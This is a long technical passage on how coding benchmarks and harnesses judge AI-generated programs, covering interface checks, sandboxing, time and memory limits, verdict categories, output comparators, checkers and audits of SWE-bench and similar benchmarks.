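Some checkers still use text patterns, which make the crudest mistakes because they cannot distinguish code from comments and miss functions created in a way the pattern doesn't cover. DagsHub's short evaluation script, *validate_and_run_code.py*, requires the code block to start with the word `def`. The script fails a correct program that begins with an import, a decorator or a comment, but accepts a function with any name at this step. The APPS harness uses a text pattern to decide whether a candidate has a class. If E came with the comment `# no class Solution needed here`, the harness would try to create a `Solution` object and reject E when it found none.

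Using the syntax tree avoids the problem with comments, but a definition in the tree only shows that the name referred to the function at one moment. In the third row, a demonstration line later replaces the function with the number 3. Conversely, the alias in the second row creates a working `max_subarray` without a definition under that name. A more elaborate check could follow simple assignments like these, but not every way a Python program can create or replace a name.

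Loading handles both cases because Python resolves the name. But it has to run the candidate's top-level code first, which is risky with untrusted code and can fail for reasons unrelated to the function. In the fourth row, the function is fine, but the file fails to load because a leftover line waits for input that never comes.

None of the three checks catches the problem with the decorated function. It needs two arguments, but `functools.wraps` makes Python's signature inspection report the original function's single parameter, so the problem appears only when the function is called.

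A loading check can find a function that the candidate never wrote. The common imports in the APPS harness include `gcd` from Python's `math` module. If a task asked for a function named `gcd` and the candidate were an empty file, the lookup would return Python's own `gcd`, which would pass the tests.

Scripts have no named object to look for, so a static check usually searches for signs that the program reads input. A text search for `input(` rejects a correct script that uses `sys.stdin.read()`. A walk over the syntax tree can list several ways of reading input, but it may count calls that never happen:

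```python
def read_numbers():
    return list(map(int, input().split()))

nums = [-2, 1, -3, 4, -1, 2, 1, -5, 4]
print(max_subarray(nums))
```

With E's function above these lines, the tree contains a call to `input`. But nothing calls `read_numbers`, so the call to `input` never runs and the script prints 6 whatever the input. The script would pass both the static check and the sample test. Running it on two inputs with different answers would reveal the error.

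### A static checker that can abstain

A static check becomes more reliable if it can return no verdict. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, built such a checker for teams of coding agents that write different modules of one program at the same time. Each agent publishes a contract listing the names, parameters and attributes that its module will offer, and the others write their code against that contract. When an agent submits its module, the checker parses the source and compares it with the latest contract, without loading the module or calling a language model.

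Each comparison *q* between a module *m* and its contract *C* ends in a pass, a failure or an abstention. The module as a whole fails only if at least one comparison does:

$$V(m,C)=\text{REJECT}\iff V_q(m,C)=\text{FAIL}\ \text{for some }q$$

An abstention therefore counts in the module's favour. The checker compares the existence and kind of each declared name, its parameters, any type annotations, simple return values and the attributes of shared classes. It also looks for leftover stubs, the placeholder functions the system generates so other agents can import a module before it is written.

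The table lists Python constructs that limit what it can establish.

| Construct | What the checker does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| `*args` and `**kwargs`, which accept any arguments | Abstains on the parameters | Accepts a function that fails when called as agreed |
| Constructor inherited from another class | Abstains on the constructor | Accepts a class that needs different arguments |
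| Missing type annotations | Abstains on the types | Accepts a function that expects another type |
| Default values | Ignores them | Accepts a parameter whose promised default is missing |
| Decorators | Reads the parameters as written | Accepts `with_limit` above |
| Aliases, imports and re-exports | Treats the name as missing | Rejects `max_subarray = solve` |
| Attributes created at runtime or outside the constructor | Does not count them | Rejects a class that has the attribute in use |

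In one example, the contract specifies an attribute named `errors`, but the class creates only `_problems`. The checker reports the missing attribute, and the agent can either change the code or publish a revised contract. A false rejection therefore does much less harm than in a benchmark, where a rejection is usually final. If the checker wrongly rejects an alias, for instance, the agent can replace it with an ordinary definition and resubmit.

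Xue and colleagues ran the system with Claude Opus 4.6 on 104 tasks that each called for a complete software library. The checker rejected 16% of submissions and found at least one violation in 54% of the tasks. Adding contracts to a version in which the agents already shared their findings lowered token use by another 13.2%. That saving also reflects the stubs and the notices about revised contracts, so it does not measure the checker alone.

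The checker would reject B and pass C, which has the same name and parameter as E.

### When the evaluator got the contract wrong

A failed interface check is evidence against the model only if the task specified the interface. Benchmarks built from real software projects often don't meet this condition. SWE-bench, a widely used one, takes a resolved issue from an open-source Python project and gives the model the issue's text and the code from before the fix. It then runs the tests that accompanied the human developers' fix. The developers wrote those tests for their own change, so the tests may depend on names or messages that only that change introduced.

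For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for incomplete descriptions. In one task, the issue describes a scikit-learn function that ignores its `copy` parameter. To pass, a solution has to raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording the maintainers chose in a discussion not shown to the model. Three developers rated each task and the most severe rating counted, so the percentages probably overstate the problem. OpenAI kept 500 tasks that passed this review and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

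Even that filter let many bad contracts through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description did not give.
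- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the description did not request.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing. It is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 if every other task was sound.

In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the result can depend on a single function name. The issue is a request for a diagram generator to use type hints, so that a parameter declared as text appears as `a : String`. The human fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. That name does not appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem without a helper of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run, so even a working fix fails.

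The other main flaw affects a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The human-written change fixed three issues in one function, but the task description covers only the last. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

Hidden interface details can also make a pass misleading. One task from the web framework Django needs a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release. In all, it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A pass on such a task may reflect the model's training data more than its ability to program.

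OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of similar design, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement on each. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

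The two counts differ partly because it is hard to say what a contract includes. A model working in a large codebase can often infer a name from neighbouring files, and the agents studied the surrounding code to separate such cases from requirements that nobody could have guessed. The flaws included overly strict tests, tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, missing requirements and misleading descriptions.

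OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so models must have passed some of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

Both audits suggest that when a candidate fails because a test cannot import or call a name, the evaluator should check whether that name appeared in the material the model received. If it didn't, and the model could not reasonably have inferred it from the surrounding code, the failure is not evidence about whether the program works.

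### Preconditions and postconditions

All the checks so far concern the interface's names, parameters, and ways of passing data in and out. Software engineers also use the word "contract" for behaviour. In Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract", a precondition is what the caller must guarantee before calling a function, and a postcondition is what the function must guarantee in return.

For `max_subarray`, the precondition is that the input is a non-empty list of at most 200,000 integers, and the postcondition is that the result is the largest sum of any contiguous run. Candidates C and E have identical interfaces, but C returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, which breaks the postcondition because no run in the list sums to 0. An interface check cannot detect this error because it doesn't test the function's answers.

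A separate question is what a program should do with an input that breaks its preconditions. E crashes on an empty list but returns `"c"` for the text `"abc"`, because Python can compare and join letters much as it compares and adds numbers. Ordinary tests would reveal neither behavior because they contain only valid inputs.

*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) measures how often generated programs reject invalid inputs. It uses 364 tasks from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP whose reference solutions begin with assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. One task asks for the lateral surface area of a cone, and its four assertions require the radius and height to be numbers and positive. Without them, the solution would return an area of about -7.02 for a radius of -1 and a height of 2.

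To build the tests, a language model translated the assertions into logical constraints. A constraint solver then searched for inputs that violate a chosen set of assertions and satisfy the others. A task with *n* assertions has $2^n-1$ such sets (15 for the cone), but some are impossible because, for example, no input can be a positive number without being a number. Lim and colleagues kept an input only if the reference solution rejected it with the assertions and ran normally without them. This rule excludes inputs that would crash the program anyway. For `max_subarray`, with E as the reference, it would exclude the empty list and could keep `"abc"`.

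The study tested five open models under three prompts: the original task, the task with its input constraints written out, and the task with both the constraints and a few examples of invalid inputs. Each table cell gives the percentage of tasks solved on ordinary tests, followed by the percentage of invalid inputs refused.

| Model | Original task | Constraints stated | Constraints and examples |
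|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 80.81 / 0.00 | 73.29 / 27.24 | 70.87 / 52.66 |
| Gemma 3 | 81.76 / 0.00 | 74.75 / 22.69 | 69.56 / 48.54 |
| Phi-4 | 75.39 / 0.00 | 71.29 / 40.71 | 72.99 / 50.73 |
| Phi-4-plus | 75.97 / 0.00 | 70.83 / 38.24 | 73.21 / 50.94 |
| Qwen3 | 74.79 / 0.00 | 70.62 / 24.29 | 69.65 / 51.83 |

Under the original prompts, the models solved about three quarters or more of the tasks with programs that rejected no invalid inputs. The prompts did not ask for input checks, and in Meyer's scheme a function has no obligation to a caller who breaks the precondition, so those programs were not necessarily all faulty. It was also sometimes doubtful whether the assertions belonged to the task. Another model classified 88.04% of the original 542 sets of assertions as fitting their task descriptions, and the study dropped the rest.

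The other two prompts give a fairer test because they state the constraints. Even when the prompt included examples, the generated programs still accepted about half of the invalid inputs. Programs that passed all the ordinary tests did little better, with average refusal rates between 51% and 59%. Passing a functional test suite therefore gives little assurance that a program handles invalid inputs correctly, even when the specification covers them. An evaluator who cares about this has to specify the required response and test for it. The specification should also define the form of a refusal, because a harness that checks for one kind of error may count another as a failure.

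All five models solved fewer ordinary tasks once the prompt included constraints, perhaps in part because some of the new assertions rejected valid inputs.

### Should a wrong name count as a wrong program?

Rejecting B is fair because the prompt gave the function's name. If the prompt had left the name out, as some prompts in Fetanat's study did, the rejection would not be evidence about the model, which would have had no information about the name the tests call.

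Even when a harness is right to reject a program, it should report interface failures separately from syntax errors. The APPS harness gives a missing function the same result code as a syntax error, so it would count B as a compile error although B compiles. A researcher who relied on that count might conclude that the model has trouble writing valid Python, when it had ignored an instruction about what to name the function.

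The harness can also repair B by adding the line `max_subarray = solve`, after which B behaves exactly like E. This is straightforward when the candidate defines only one top-level function and it takes the right number of arguments. If the candidate defines several functions, trying each and keeping the best result gives the model extra attempts that a correctly named program does not get. It is safer to set the repair rule before running any tests, for instance by repairing only programs with a single eligible function.

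The evaluator can then report two scores. With a test suite that includes negative lists and a long list under a time limit, one of the five candidates (20%) passes as delivered, and two (40%) pass after renaming. The 20% score is relevant to someone who wants to use the code without editing it. The 40% score is closer to how often the model found an adequate method.

Renaming functions would not make the rejected pylint fixes pass, because a valid fix may have no function that does what `get_annotation` does. Fair tests for that task would have to generate the diagram and check for `a : String`, the result the issue asked for.

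## Running the program safely and recording a verdict

Of the five candidates, C, D and E can run as delivered, and B can run after renaming. Running them gives the first direct evidence about their answers, but it also exposes the evaluator's computer to code that nobody has read.

### Why unknown code needs isolation

A program can do harm without being malicious. A cleanup step with a wrong path can delete the evaluator's files, and a loop that keeps starting new processes can freeze the machine. For this reason, AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* calls ordinary buggy software "untrusted". The term refers to the precautions taken when running a program and is not a judgment of its author.

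Chen and colleagues designed their 2021 sandbox to stop a program from changing the host computer or network, staying there after the run, accessing sensitive resources or sending data out. Ordinary containers, such as Docker's, give a program its own set of files but can share resources with the host, which a malicious program might exploit. The sandbox therefore used gVisor, which places an emulated version of those resources between the program and the host. Firewall rules blocked every network connection that the experiment did not need.

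OpenAI's *human-eval*, the public code released with the benchmark, left most of this to its users. The line that runs the candidates is inactive by default, so users see a warning before they enable it. Its `reliability_guard` function disables operations such as deleting files and killing other processes. Documentation from All Hands AI, which reuses the function, warns that the function is not a security sandbox.

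A harness can combine several layers of protection, most of which can also break a correct program:

| Layer | What it prevents | Correct programs it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | A crash or endless loop that stops the harness | Almost none |
| Container | Access to the host's files and other processes | Those that need software missing from the container |
| No network | Sending data out or downloading code | Those that fetch data |
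| Read-only files | Changes to the tests or installed packages | Those that write temporary files, unless the harness provides a folder for them |
| Memory cap | Using up the machine's memory | Those with brief peaks in memory use |
| Process cap | Starting processes without end | Those that divide their work among many processes |
| Time cap | Running forever | Slow ones, or any program on a busy machine |

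These restrictions belong in the execution contract, and the task description should list any that might affect a reasonable solution. A Python harness can set some of the limits with the standard `resource` module. *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a developer's blog post, uses it to limit processor time, memory and file size. The file size limit keeps a program that prints forever from filling the disk. The memory limit counts all the address space a program reserves, which can be far more than it uses, so a tight limit may stop a harmless program.

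### From loading to a verdict

Suppose the tests for `max_subarray` are the sample, the list `[-3,-1,-2]` and a list of 200,000 numbers, in that order. A typical run has five steps:

1. The harness compiles the program or, in Python, checks its syntax.
2. It starts a new process with the limits in place, loads the program and finds the function.
3. It calls the function on the first test and monitors time and memory.
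4. If the call finishes, it compares the output with the expected one.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other tests, then records a verdict.

Programming contests have standard names for the verdicts. The definitions below follow *AutoCode* (2025) and *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), two studies of language models and contest problems.

| Verdict | Condition | Likely fault in the program | Other possible causes |
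|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Every output is right and within the limits | None that the tests can detect | Weak tests, or tests that never ran |
| Compile error | The program does not compile or parse | Invalid syntax, or a type error in some languages | Faulty extraction, wrong language version |
| Runtime error | The program ends abnormally | A bad index, division by zero | A missing package, a limit on recursion depth |
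| Wrong answer | The program finishes with a wrong output | A faulty method or a misread task | A wrong expected output, too strict a comparator |
| Time limit exceeded | A test takes too long | A slow method or an endless loop | A busy machine, a tight limit, waiting for input |
| Memory limit exceeded | A test uses too much memory | Storing too much, runaway recursion | A cap that leaves no room for brief peaks |

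A gets a compile error. B has no standard verdict, since the contest categories don't include a missing function. C gets a wrong answer on the second test, D exceeds the time limit on the third, and E is accepted.

The categories can also hide what went wrong. *Idea First, Code Later* counts refusals and programs in the wrong language as compile or runtime errors. The rules of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, have no separate category for formatting errors, so a misspelled word in the output counts as a wrong answer.

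A program with several faults can get different verdicts from different harnesses. Suppose a sixth candidate adds up every run, as D does, but starts its best sum at 0, as C does. It gives a wrong answer on the second test and runs out of time on the third. Kattis, a judging system used in many contests, stops at the first error, according to NWERC's *Kattis team guide*, so it would report a wrong answer. If the long list came first, it would report a timeout. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) instead records the worst verdict on a fixed scale that ranks a timeout as worse than a wrong answer, so test order would not matter. Counts of failure types from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same rule.

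Even a single fault can produce conflicting error reports. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 contest problems in which a program has to query a judge program, called an interactor, to get the information it needs. One model's solution repeatedly split a list in two without allowing for an empty part, and it recursed until it exceeded the 256 MB memory limit. The operating system reported a crash, while the interactor reported a wrong answer because it had received none. The harness could assign the right verdict because it had recorded peak memory use.

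Simpler harnesses lose this information. *human-eval* records only "passed", "timed out" or "failed". A harness on Hugging Face adapted from the same code counts any process that ends without reporting a result as timed out. If the operating system kills a program for using too much memory, that harness logs a timeout, as if the program had been slow.

### Why D fails only on long lists

For a list of *n* numbers, D's inner loop runs this many times:

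$$n+(n-1)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

E needs about *n* steps. At ten million steps a second, their times are roughly as follows:

| Length of list | D's steps | D's time | E's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (the sample) | 45 | Under 0.001 s | Under 0.001 s |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.05 s | Under 0.001 s |
| 5,000 | 12,502,500 | 1.25 s | Under 0.001 s |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 5 s | 0.001 s |
| 200,000 | 20,000,100,000 | 33 minutes | 0.02 s |

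With a five-second limit, D passes every test with fewer than about 10,000 numbers. The task allows lists twenty times as long, but D and E get the same verdict if the test suite has no lists that long.

Official contest tests can have the same gap. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that got full marks on a USA Computing Olympiad problem, although one of its loops could run 40 billion (200,000²) times. Arbiter, an AI agent that judges programs, found the loop and generated an input that triggered it. The program then exceeded the time limit on a judging server.

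### Setting the time limit

The simplest choice is a fixed time limit. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* allows five seconds per test and treats every timeout as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. But it runs at most three public tests per problem, and public tests are usually small. D would easily finish them in time, so a timeout more likely comes from an endless loop or a program waiting for input.

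Other harnesses scale the limit to a program known to be correct. EvalPlus' *Program Execution*, the documentation for an extended version of HumanEval and MBPP, gives this formula:

$$T=\max(T_{\text{base}},\;k\,T_{\text{ref}})$$

*T*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference solution's running time, *k* is 4 by default, and *T*<sub>base</sub> is the minimum time limit, which is one second by default. If E is the reference and takes 0.02 seconds on the longest list, four times that is 0.08 seconds, so the minimum applies. D would then fail on lists of more than about 4,500 numbers.

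Scaling the time limit from the reference's run time relies on other correct programs running at a similar speed. Suppose the reference uses a fast numerical library and takes 0.5 seconds, which gives a limit of two seconds. A plain Python loop using the same method but running 30 times slower would need 15 seconds and fail. Kattis reduces this risk by multiplying the run time of the *slowest* accepted solution, according to the notes on its *problem package format*. This works best if the problem setters include solutions in several languages and styles. Since September 2025, they have also been able to set an explicit limit in the Kattis format. Li and colleagues allowed more time for Python and Java than for C++.

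Whether a program meets a time limit also depends on the machine's speed. After Codeforces upgraded its judging servers, it doubled the measured times for problems whose limits nobody had updated, so a run of 400 milliseconds counted as 800.

### Processor time and wall-clock time

Wall-clock time is the time from start to finish, while processor time counts only the time processors spend on the program. The two are close when a program runs alone on one processor and never has to wait. A busy machine increases wall-clock time much more than processor time. EvalPlus advises against running 64 jobs in parallel on a machine with four cores. Each job would get about a sixteenth of a core, so a program that needs half a second of processor time would take about eight seconds of wall-clock time. It would fail a five-second limit on wall-clock time but pass a five-second limit on processor time.

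A limit on processor time alone won't reliably stop a program that waits forever, because waiting uses almost no processor time. It can also penalise programs that use several cores, since four cores working for one second use four seconds of processor time. Li and colleagues enforced their limits in processor time but added a generous wall-clock cap to stop programs that hang.

Measuring both processor time and wall-clock time helps to explain a timeout, because wall-clock time alone doesn't distinguish a program that is waiting from one that is computing. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a program left its answer in the output buffer, where the interactor could not read it. Each program waited for the other, and the log showed no processor time. Another program used almost 20 seconds of processor time on preparations before sending its first query.

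Li and colleagues give programs that hang a separate "idle" label. It accounts for 40.1% of the failures of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 1.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. In many of the stalled runs, the program had not sent any queries, and some programs were waiting for data that the task never supplies. Recording these runs as "time limit exceeded" might suggest that the model chose slow algorithms, when the error was in how its programs expected to receive input.

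If the evaluator suspects a slow algorithm, they can time the program on lists of increasing length. When the list doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 numbers, D takes four times as long. A program that is slow only because the machine is busy would not show this pattern.

### Other causes of false rejects

Memory limits can also cause good programs to fail. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit above which the system kills it. If the two are equal, a brief peak in memory use can end a run that would have succeeded.

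Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures the effect of resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. When each task was guaranteed its recommended resources but could not exceed them, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. This rate fell to 2.1% when the limit was tripled and to 0.5% when it was removed. Tripling the limit did not raise scores significantly, since most of the runs it saved would have failed anyway. Removing it raised scores by six points over the strict limit, largely because agents could use approaches that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages. Anthropic therefore recommends a hard limit high enough to prevent accidental kills but not high enough to raise scores noticeably. A single short function is less sensitive to memory limits than these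 long tasks, unless the harness runs many programs at once.

The installed packages and their versions can also change the verdict. One OpenAI user reported that a generated program failed because the harness lacked the scientific package `scipy`. A program that uses `np.int` from the numerical library NumPy runs with version 1.23 but crashes with 1.24, which removed that name. A harness that installs the latest packages before each evaluation can therefore give the same program different verdicts in different months.

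*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, 2026) includes such drift among the defects that build up in benchmarks. It reports defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show how each update affects old results. Changing the agents' environment requires new runs, but existing runs can be regraded if only the checker changes.

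Some programs give different results on identical tests. Python changes the internal order of a set of words each time it starts, so a program that returns `list(set(words))` may return them in the required order in one run and not in the next. If the order matters, such a program is wrong even when it passes. Rerunning only the failed runs makes it more likely to be accepted. A program that passes half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three runs.

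A retry is safer when the harness can show that something other than the generated code caused the failure. Arefin marked network, database and browser failures as operational errors, kept them separate from the models' failures and requeued the jobs. Such jobs should have no verdict until they have run properly.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. The agents write new code in each run, so these figures do not show how much of the variation comes from the harness.

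### Why a pass needs a positive signal

A harness might treat a run without errors as a pass. This fails if the tests never run. HumanEval puts its tests inside a function named `check`, and a similar function for `max_subarray` could look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([-2, 1, -3, 4, -1, 2, 1, -5, 4]) == 6
    assert candidate([-3, -1, -2]) == -1
```

Loading this code after candidate C causes no error, because it defines `check` without calling it. Every program that loads would pass. Fetanat's study mentions an earlier scorer that could make this mistake on HumanEval. The harness needs two more lines:

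```python
check(max_subarray)
record("passed")
```

C now fails the second assertion, so execution never reaches `record`. In the harness Fetanat used for the study's results, a program passes only if a success signal arrives after all the tests finish. A process that ends normally without the signal fails. Fetanat notes that these safeguards are not a security boundary against code written to deceive the grader.

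### Testing the harness itself

A harness is also a program, so it needs its own tests. A positive control is a correct program the harness should accept, and a negative control is a faulty one it should reject. Fetanat's harness accepted all 421 reference solutions (164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP) and rejected every negative control Fetanat tried, including programs that returned nothing and programs that exited cleanly without completing the tests.

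Positive controls can expose errors that ordinary results hide. The scorer from the original study could not process the tests for 11 HumanEval problems, so it gave every answer to them a zero. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solved 41.57% of the 421 problems under that scorer and 44.18% under the new harness, a difference of exactly 11 problems. A failed reference solution would have raised suspicion about the scorer, whereas the model's zeros could have been mistaken for low scores on hard problems.

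The reference solutions cannot reveal every false reject, because they follow the conventions that the tests assume. In Fetanat's study, for example, every MBPP reference solution passed even though the prompts left out the function names. When Fetanat added the names and generated new answers with the base model, the share of MBPP problems solved within 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. To detect this kind of fault, the controls should include correct programs written by people or models that saw only the prompt.

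Contest sites have many submissions with known verdicts, and Li and colleagues used them to compare their offline harness with the official judges. For each problem, they collected 15 submissions that the official judge had accepted and 15 that it had rejected, and made 15 faulty programs by slightly altering existing submissions. Language models drafted the test generators and interactors. Li and colleagues kept a draft only if the harness agreed with the official judge on all 30 submissions and rejected all 15 altered programs. After three rounds of revision, 31 of the 322 problems still needed human experts.

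In one of these problems, the program must find a hidden list of numbers from 1 to 4 by asking about the triangles they form, or answer -1 if the list cannot be determined. The lists `[1,1,1,2]` and `[1,1,1,4]` give the same reply to every question, so -1 is correct for both. The drafted interactor rejected that answer because it assumed that a list of four or more numbers could be determined whenever some three of them formed a triangle. The experts replaced this rule and checked the new one on every possible list of three to nine numbers.

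Agreement on 15 correct programs is good evidence but does not rule out errors. A harness that wrongly rejected one correct program in ten would still accept all 15 about 21% of the time, if its errors were independent. Li and colleagues also submitted five model-written programs per problem to the official sites that allowed it. This check compared only acceptance and rejection, so it could not confirm that the harness gave the right reason for a failure.

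Smaller tools have similar checks. *human-eval* includes six sample answers that should produce a score of exactly 0.5. Kattis's problem tools run correct and faulty solutions and compare each verdict with the expected one. The five `max_subarray` candidates could serve as controls, each with an expected verdict. If D passes, for example, the long test is missing or the time limit isn't working. The controls should run with as many parallel jobs as the real evaluation, because a harness that accepts E on an idle machine may reject it on a busy one.

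## Deciding whether an output is right

An equality test is enough for the single integer that `max_subarray` returns, but decimals, printed text and tasks with several right answers need more complex rules. A bad rule, a bad test input or a wrong stored answer can cause a correct program to fail or a wrong one to pass.

### Comparators from strict to lenient

Suppose a variant of the `max_subarray` task asks for a script that prints the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers, followed by that run's average. In the sample, the run 4, -1, 2, 1 has the largest sum, 6, and its average is 1.5, so the stored output is `6 1.5`. The table shows how four comparators judge five possible outputs. The first compares every character. The second splits the text into tokens at spaces and line breaks and compares those. The third compares the tokens as numbers, and the fourth does the same but allows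 an error of up to 10<sup>-6</sup>.

| Printed output | Exact text | Tokens | Numbers | Numbers within 10<sup>-6</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `6 1.5` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `6` and `1.5` on separate lines | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `6 1.50` | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `6 1.4999999` | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| `6 1.4` | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

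Programming contests usually accept differences in spacing. ICPC's *2024 JudgingNotes* (2024) allow an extra blank at the end of a line but treat a gigabyte of blanks as a wrong answer. Leaving out the space between two numbers is also an error, since `61.5` is a single number. The default comparator in Kattis's *problem package format* compares output token by token and ignores capitalisation unless the problem setter decides otherwise. It treats tokens as numbers only if the setter has specified a tolerance, so without one it rejects `3.14000000e-2` when the stored answer is `0.0314`, although the two are equal. Exact text comparison is the right choice when the layout is part of the task, such as drawing a pyramid of asterisks.

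A tolerance can be absolute, relative or both. Contests often accept an answer *a* if it is close enough to the expected value *e* by either measure:

$$|a-e|\le\max(\varepsilon_{\text{abs}},\;\varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\,|e|)$$

NWERC's *Jury Advice* (2025) gives two examples with the absolute and relative tolerances both set to 10<sup>-6</sup>. If the correct answer is 0.005, the absolute tolerance allows the larger error, so anything from 0.004999 to 0.005001 passes. If it is 5000, the relative tolerance allows the larger error, and the range is 4999.995 to 5000.005.

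EvalPlus adds the two terms instead of taking the larger. According to Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, its rule for single decimal numbers is

$$|a-e|\le\varepsilon_t+10^{-7}|e|$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the task's own tolerance, or 10<sup>-6</sup> if the task has none. An answer of 4999.996 instead of 5000 passes NWERC's rule and fails this one, which allows an error of only about 0.0005.

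Comparisons of decimal outputs need some tolerance because computers store most decimals inexactly. In one of Usami and colleagues' examples, a function returns the fractional part of 123.000001. A test expected 0.000001, but the reference solution returned 9.999999974752427 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, so an exact comparison failed.

A tolerance can let wrong integer answers pass. If the correct answer is 3,000,000, a relative tolerance of 10<sup>-6</sup> accepts any answer within 3 of it, including one that is off by one. The comparator should therefore use the tolerance only for values that the task defines as real numbers.

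When the harness calls a function directly, it compares Python values instead of text. Python treats `1`, `1.0` and `True` as equal, but not the list `[1, 2]` and the tuple `(1, 2)`. A plain equality check therefore passes a function that returns `True` when the expected result is `1`, and fails one that returns a tuple with the right contents when the expected result is a list. An evaluator who cares about either case needs a rule for types as well as values.

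### Tasks with several right answers

Suppose a function has to return the first and last positions of a run with the largest sum. For `[2,-2,2]`, the largest sum is 2, and the pairs (0, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2) are all correct. A test that compares the output with one stored pair would reject the other two.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces have more than one right answer, and *CodeElo* (2025) found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen contest problems needed special judging code. Listing every right answer is seldom practical. Topological sorting, one of Wang and colleagues' examples, means putting items in an order that respects given dependencies, and ten items with no dependencies between them have 3,628,800 valid orders.

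The solution is a checker, a program that tests whether an answer has the required properties. For topological sorting, it confirms that each item appears exactly once and comes after everything it depends on. For the positions task, a checker could look like this:

```python
def check(nums, answer, best):
    first, last = answer
    if not 0 <= first <= last < len(nums):
        return False
    return sum(nums[first:last + 1]) == best
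```

Here `best` is the largest sum, which a reference solution such as E supplies. The range check is easy to forget, but without it the checker would accept the pair (1, 0), an empty run with sum 0, whenever `best` is 0.

In the convention Codeforces describes, a checker reads the test input, the candidate's output and the jury's answer. It needs the jury's answer when a task asks for the best solution, because a valid run may not have the largest sum. If a candidate finds a valid run with a sum larger than `best`, the jury's answer is wrong. The code above would reject that candidate, so a better checker would report this case separately.

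A checker can also work without a stored answer. *Solvita* (2026), a system that uses language models to solve contest problems, prompts a model to write such checkers. If the answer is unique, the checker recomputes it by a slow, simple method. Otherwise, it tests the answer's properties. The prompt is based on the assumption that verifying an answer is far easier than finding one, which is true of topological sorting but not of every task. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) mention checkers that would have to decide whether two networks have the same structure, or compute geometric intersections very precisely. They needed human experts for the checkers or input validators in fewer than 5% of cases.

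Checkers written by language models need testing too. Wang and colleagues found that their model's checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. To catch faults, they gave each checker the sample output as both the candidate's answer and the jury's. This exposes a checker that rejects everything, but a checker that only compares the two texts will still pass. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) adds a second stage in which a model reviews and repairs the checker.

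Shi and colleagues use a more demanding test, in which an agent gives each checker plausible wrong answers and right answers that differ from the stored one. If the checker misjudges either kind, the agent repairs it. The agent uses tiny inputs and has a second model audit the reasoning, to avoid repairs based on answers wrongly labelled as right. On 1,000 problems with special judging rules, the repairs raised the share of correct programs accepted from 95.50% to 96.62%, and the share of wrong programs rejected from 82.08% to 84.04%.

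Some evaluators leave these problems out, as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) did. Verdicts on the remaining problems are easier to trust, but few of those problems require a program to construct something, such as a route or a schedule.

### Inputs that the task rules out

The `max_subarray` task specifies a non-empty list. If a test supplies an empty list and expects 0, the incorrect candidate C passes and the correct candidate E crashes. Unless the specification says how a program should handle an input that breaks its requirements, the result of a test on that input is not evidence of whether the program is correct.

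An input validator is a program that checks each test input against the task's constraints before any candidate runs. For `max_subarray`, a few lines are enough:

```python
def valid(nums):
    return (type(nums) is list
            and 1 <= len(nums) <= 200_000
            and all(type(x) is int for x in nums))
```

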